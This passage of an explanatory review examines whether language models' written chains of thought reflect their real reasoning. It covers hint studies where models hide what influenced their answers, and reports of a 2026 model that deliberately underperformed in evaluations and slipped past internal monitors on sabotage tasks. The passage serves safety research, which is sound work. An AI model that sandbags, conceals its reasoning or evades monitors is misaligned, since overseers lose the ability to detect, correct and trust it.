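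A step such as "B = 2 + 3, B = 5" gives a value and the numbers it came from, but doesn't describe how the model added them. Kudo's patching results are therefore evidence that the chain reflects the computation only in its values and their order. Many ordinary chains also give reasons, such as why the model rejected an option or preferred one plan to another. The arithmetic results offer little support for believing those reasons, because the experiments tested nothing like them.

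### Causes that a chain leaves out

A chain may also leave out something that determined the answer, even if everything it says about the model's method is true. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the chain mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) used less direct hints in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right option was always A. Models then chose A more often and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

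Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran hint tests on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Cox and colleagues' summary, the models revealed their use of a hint in less than 20% of samples. According to Boppana and colleagues, the paper also found that reinforcement learning made chains more faithful at first, but that the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure.

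A model's answer can depend on its written steps even when those steps omit a hint that influenced it. Suppose a note beside the running example suggests that A is 8, and the model writes "B = 7, A = 1 + 7, A = 8". Changing the 7 might well change the answer. If it did, the hint would have acted through the chain, like the effects measured in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* An experimenter who only altered steps would find that the answer depends on the chain and would have no reason to suspect the note.

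A reader can check the equations in an arithmetic chain for errors such as 2 + 3 = 7. In a question that calls for judgement, a hint can affect which considerations the model writes down, and all of them may be true, so checking each one may not reveal the hint's influence. Patching and corrupted chains test whether the answer depends on the text, but they can't show that the text includes everything the answer depends on.

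### Tasks that a model cannot do without writing

Most hints in these studies are easy to use. A model can adopt a suggested option without any intermediate steps, so it has no need to write about it. A chain should be more informative when the model has to write in order to succeed. Korbak and colleagues give the basis for this argument with their description of the chain as working memory. It can be set out as follows:

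1. Between one written token and the next, a model can perform only a limited number of operations one after another.
2. The task requires more operations in sequence than that.
3. The model solves the task without having memorised the answer.
4. Therefore, some intermediate results passed through the written tokens.
5. Those results appear in a form that a reader can understand.
6. Therefore, the chain shows the reader part of the computation.

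The limit on sequential operations is the firmest premise, because it follows from the number of layers. Whether a given task exceeds that limit is much harder to establish. The theorems about long expressions don't show whether short problems exceed it, and a low score without a chain may only be due to a poor prompt. Yu's reversed five-step sums come closest to a clear case of a task that exceeds the limit.

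Memorisation can make a hard problem easy, and the changed word problems above show that this is a practical concern. Memorisation is less of a concern with freshly generated problems, as long as there are too many possible problems to memorise.

Written reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer isn't necessarily readable, because the model could pass on its results in a private code made of ordinary words. Filler such as rows of dots is less of a concern, since it cannot replace a long sequence of steps that each depend on the one before.

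Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion covers only the part of the computation that had to go through the text. A reader still can't tell which sentences carried that part, or rule out a simple influence, such as a hint, on a task that is otherwise hard.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the argument in 2025 by making the hints hard to use. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* reported that when models could use a hint only by working it out in writing, their chains nearly always showed that work. In the earlier hint studies, a model could use the hint without any written work, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the results. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) draws a related conclusion about deliberate concealment.

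A safety monitor, though, can rely on written reasoning only if the model needs to write out the harmful part. A model may need many dependent steps to plan a long attack on a computer network, but it may need almost none to decide to give a wrong answer on purpose, even if the question is difficult.

### A threshold that moves

The argument becomes weaker if developers build models that do more computation between one written token and the next. For example, GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of Baherwani and colleagues' nested sums without writing out any steps, so the argument no longer applies to that model on those problems.

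OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

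OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This inference depends on the argument from necessity, which doesn't cover simple decisions such as underperforming on purpose. OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

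OpenAI had been more optimistic six months earlier, in March 2026, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over their chains of thought. The trend has continued since Astra's release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report as stating that the later GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

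In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked the problem to ordinary progress in training. Models do better without a chain when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately, and some architecture changes also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects chains to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

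One such architectural change is the looped design of models like Ouro-1.4B, which reuses layers to raise the limit on sequential operations. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses this design. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra's chains than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until models reason in ways people cannot read at all.

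draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that lower perplexity consistently goes with more ability to work without writing. The post asks all leading developers to publish how the perplexity of their base models relates to the length of task that their models can complete without a chain. Outsiders could then estimate which tasks still require written reasoning.

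A model that is better at solving problems without a chain may still use its chain, as Qwen2.5-7B did on Kudo's sums. But the architecture didn't force it to, and the next model might not depend on its chain if the developer trains it differently.
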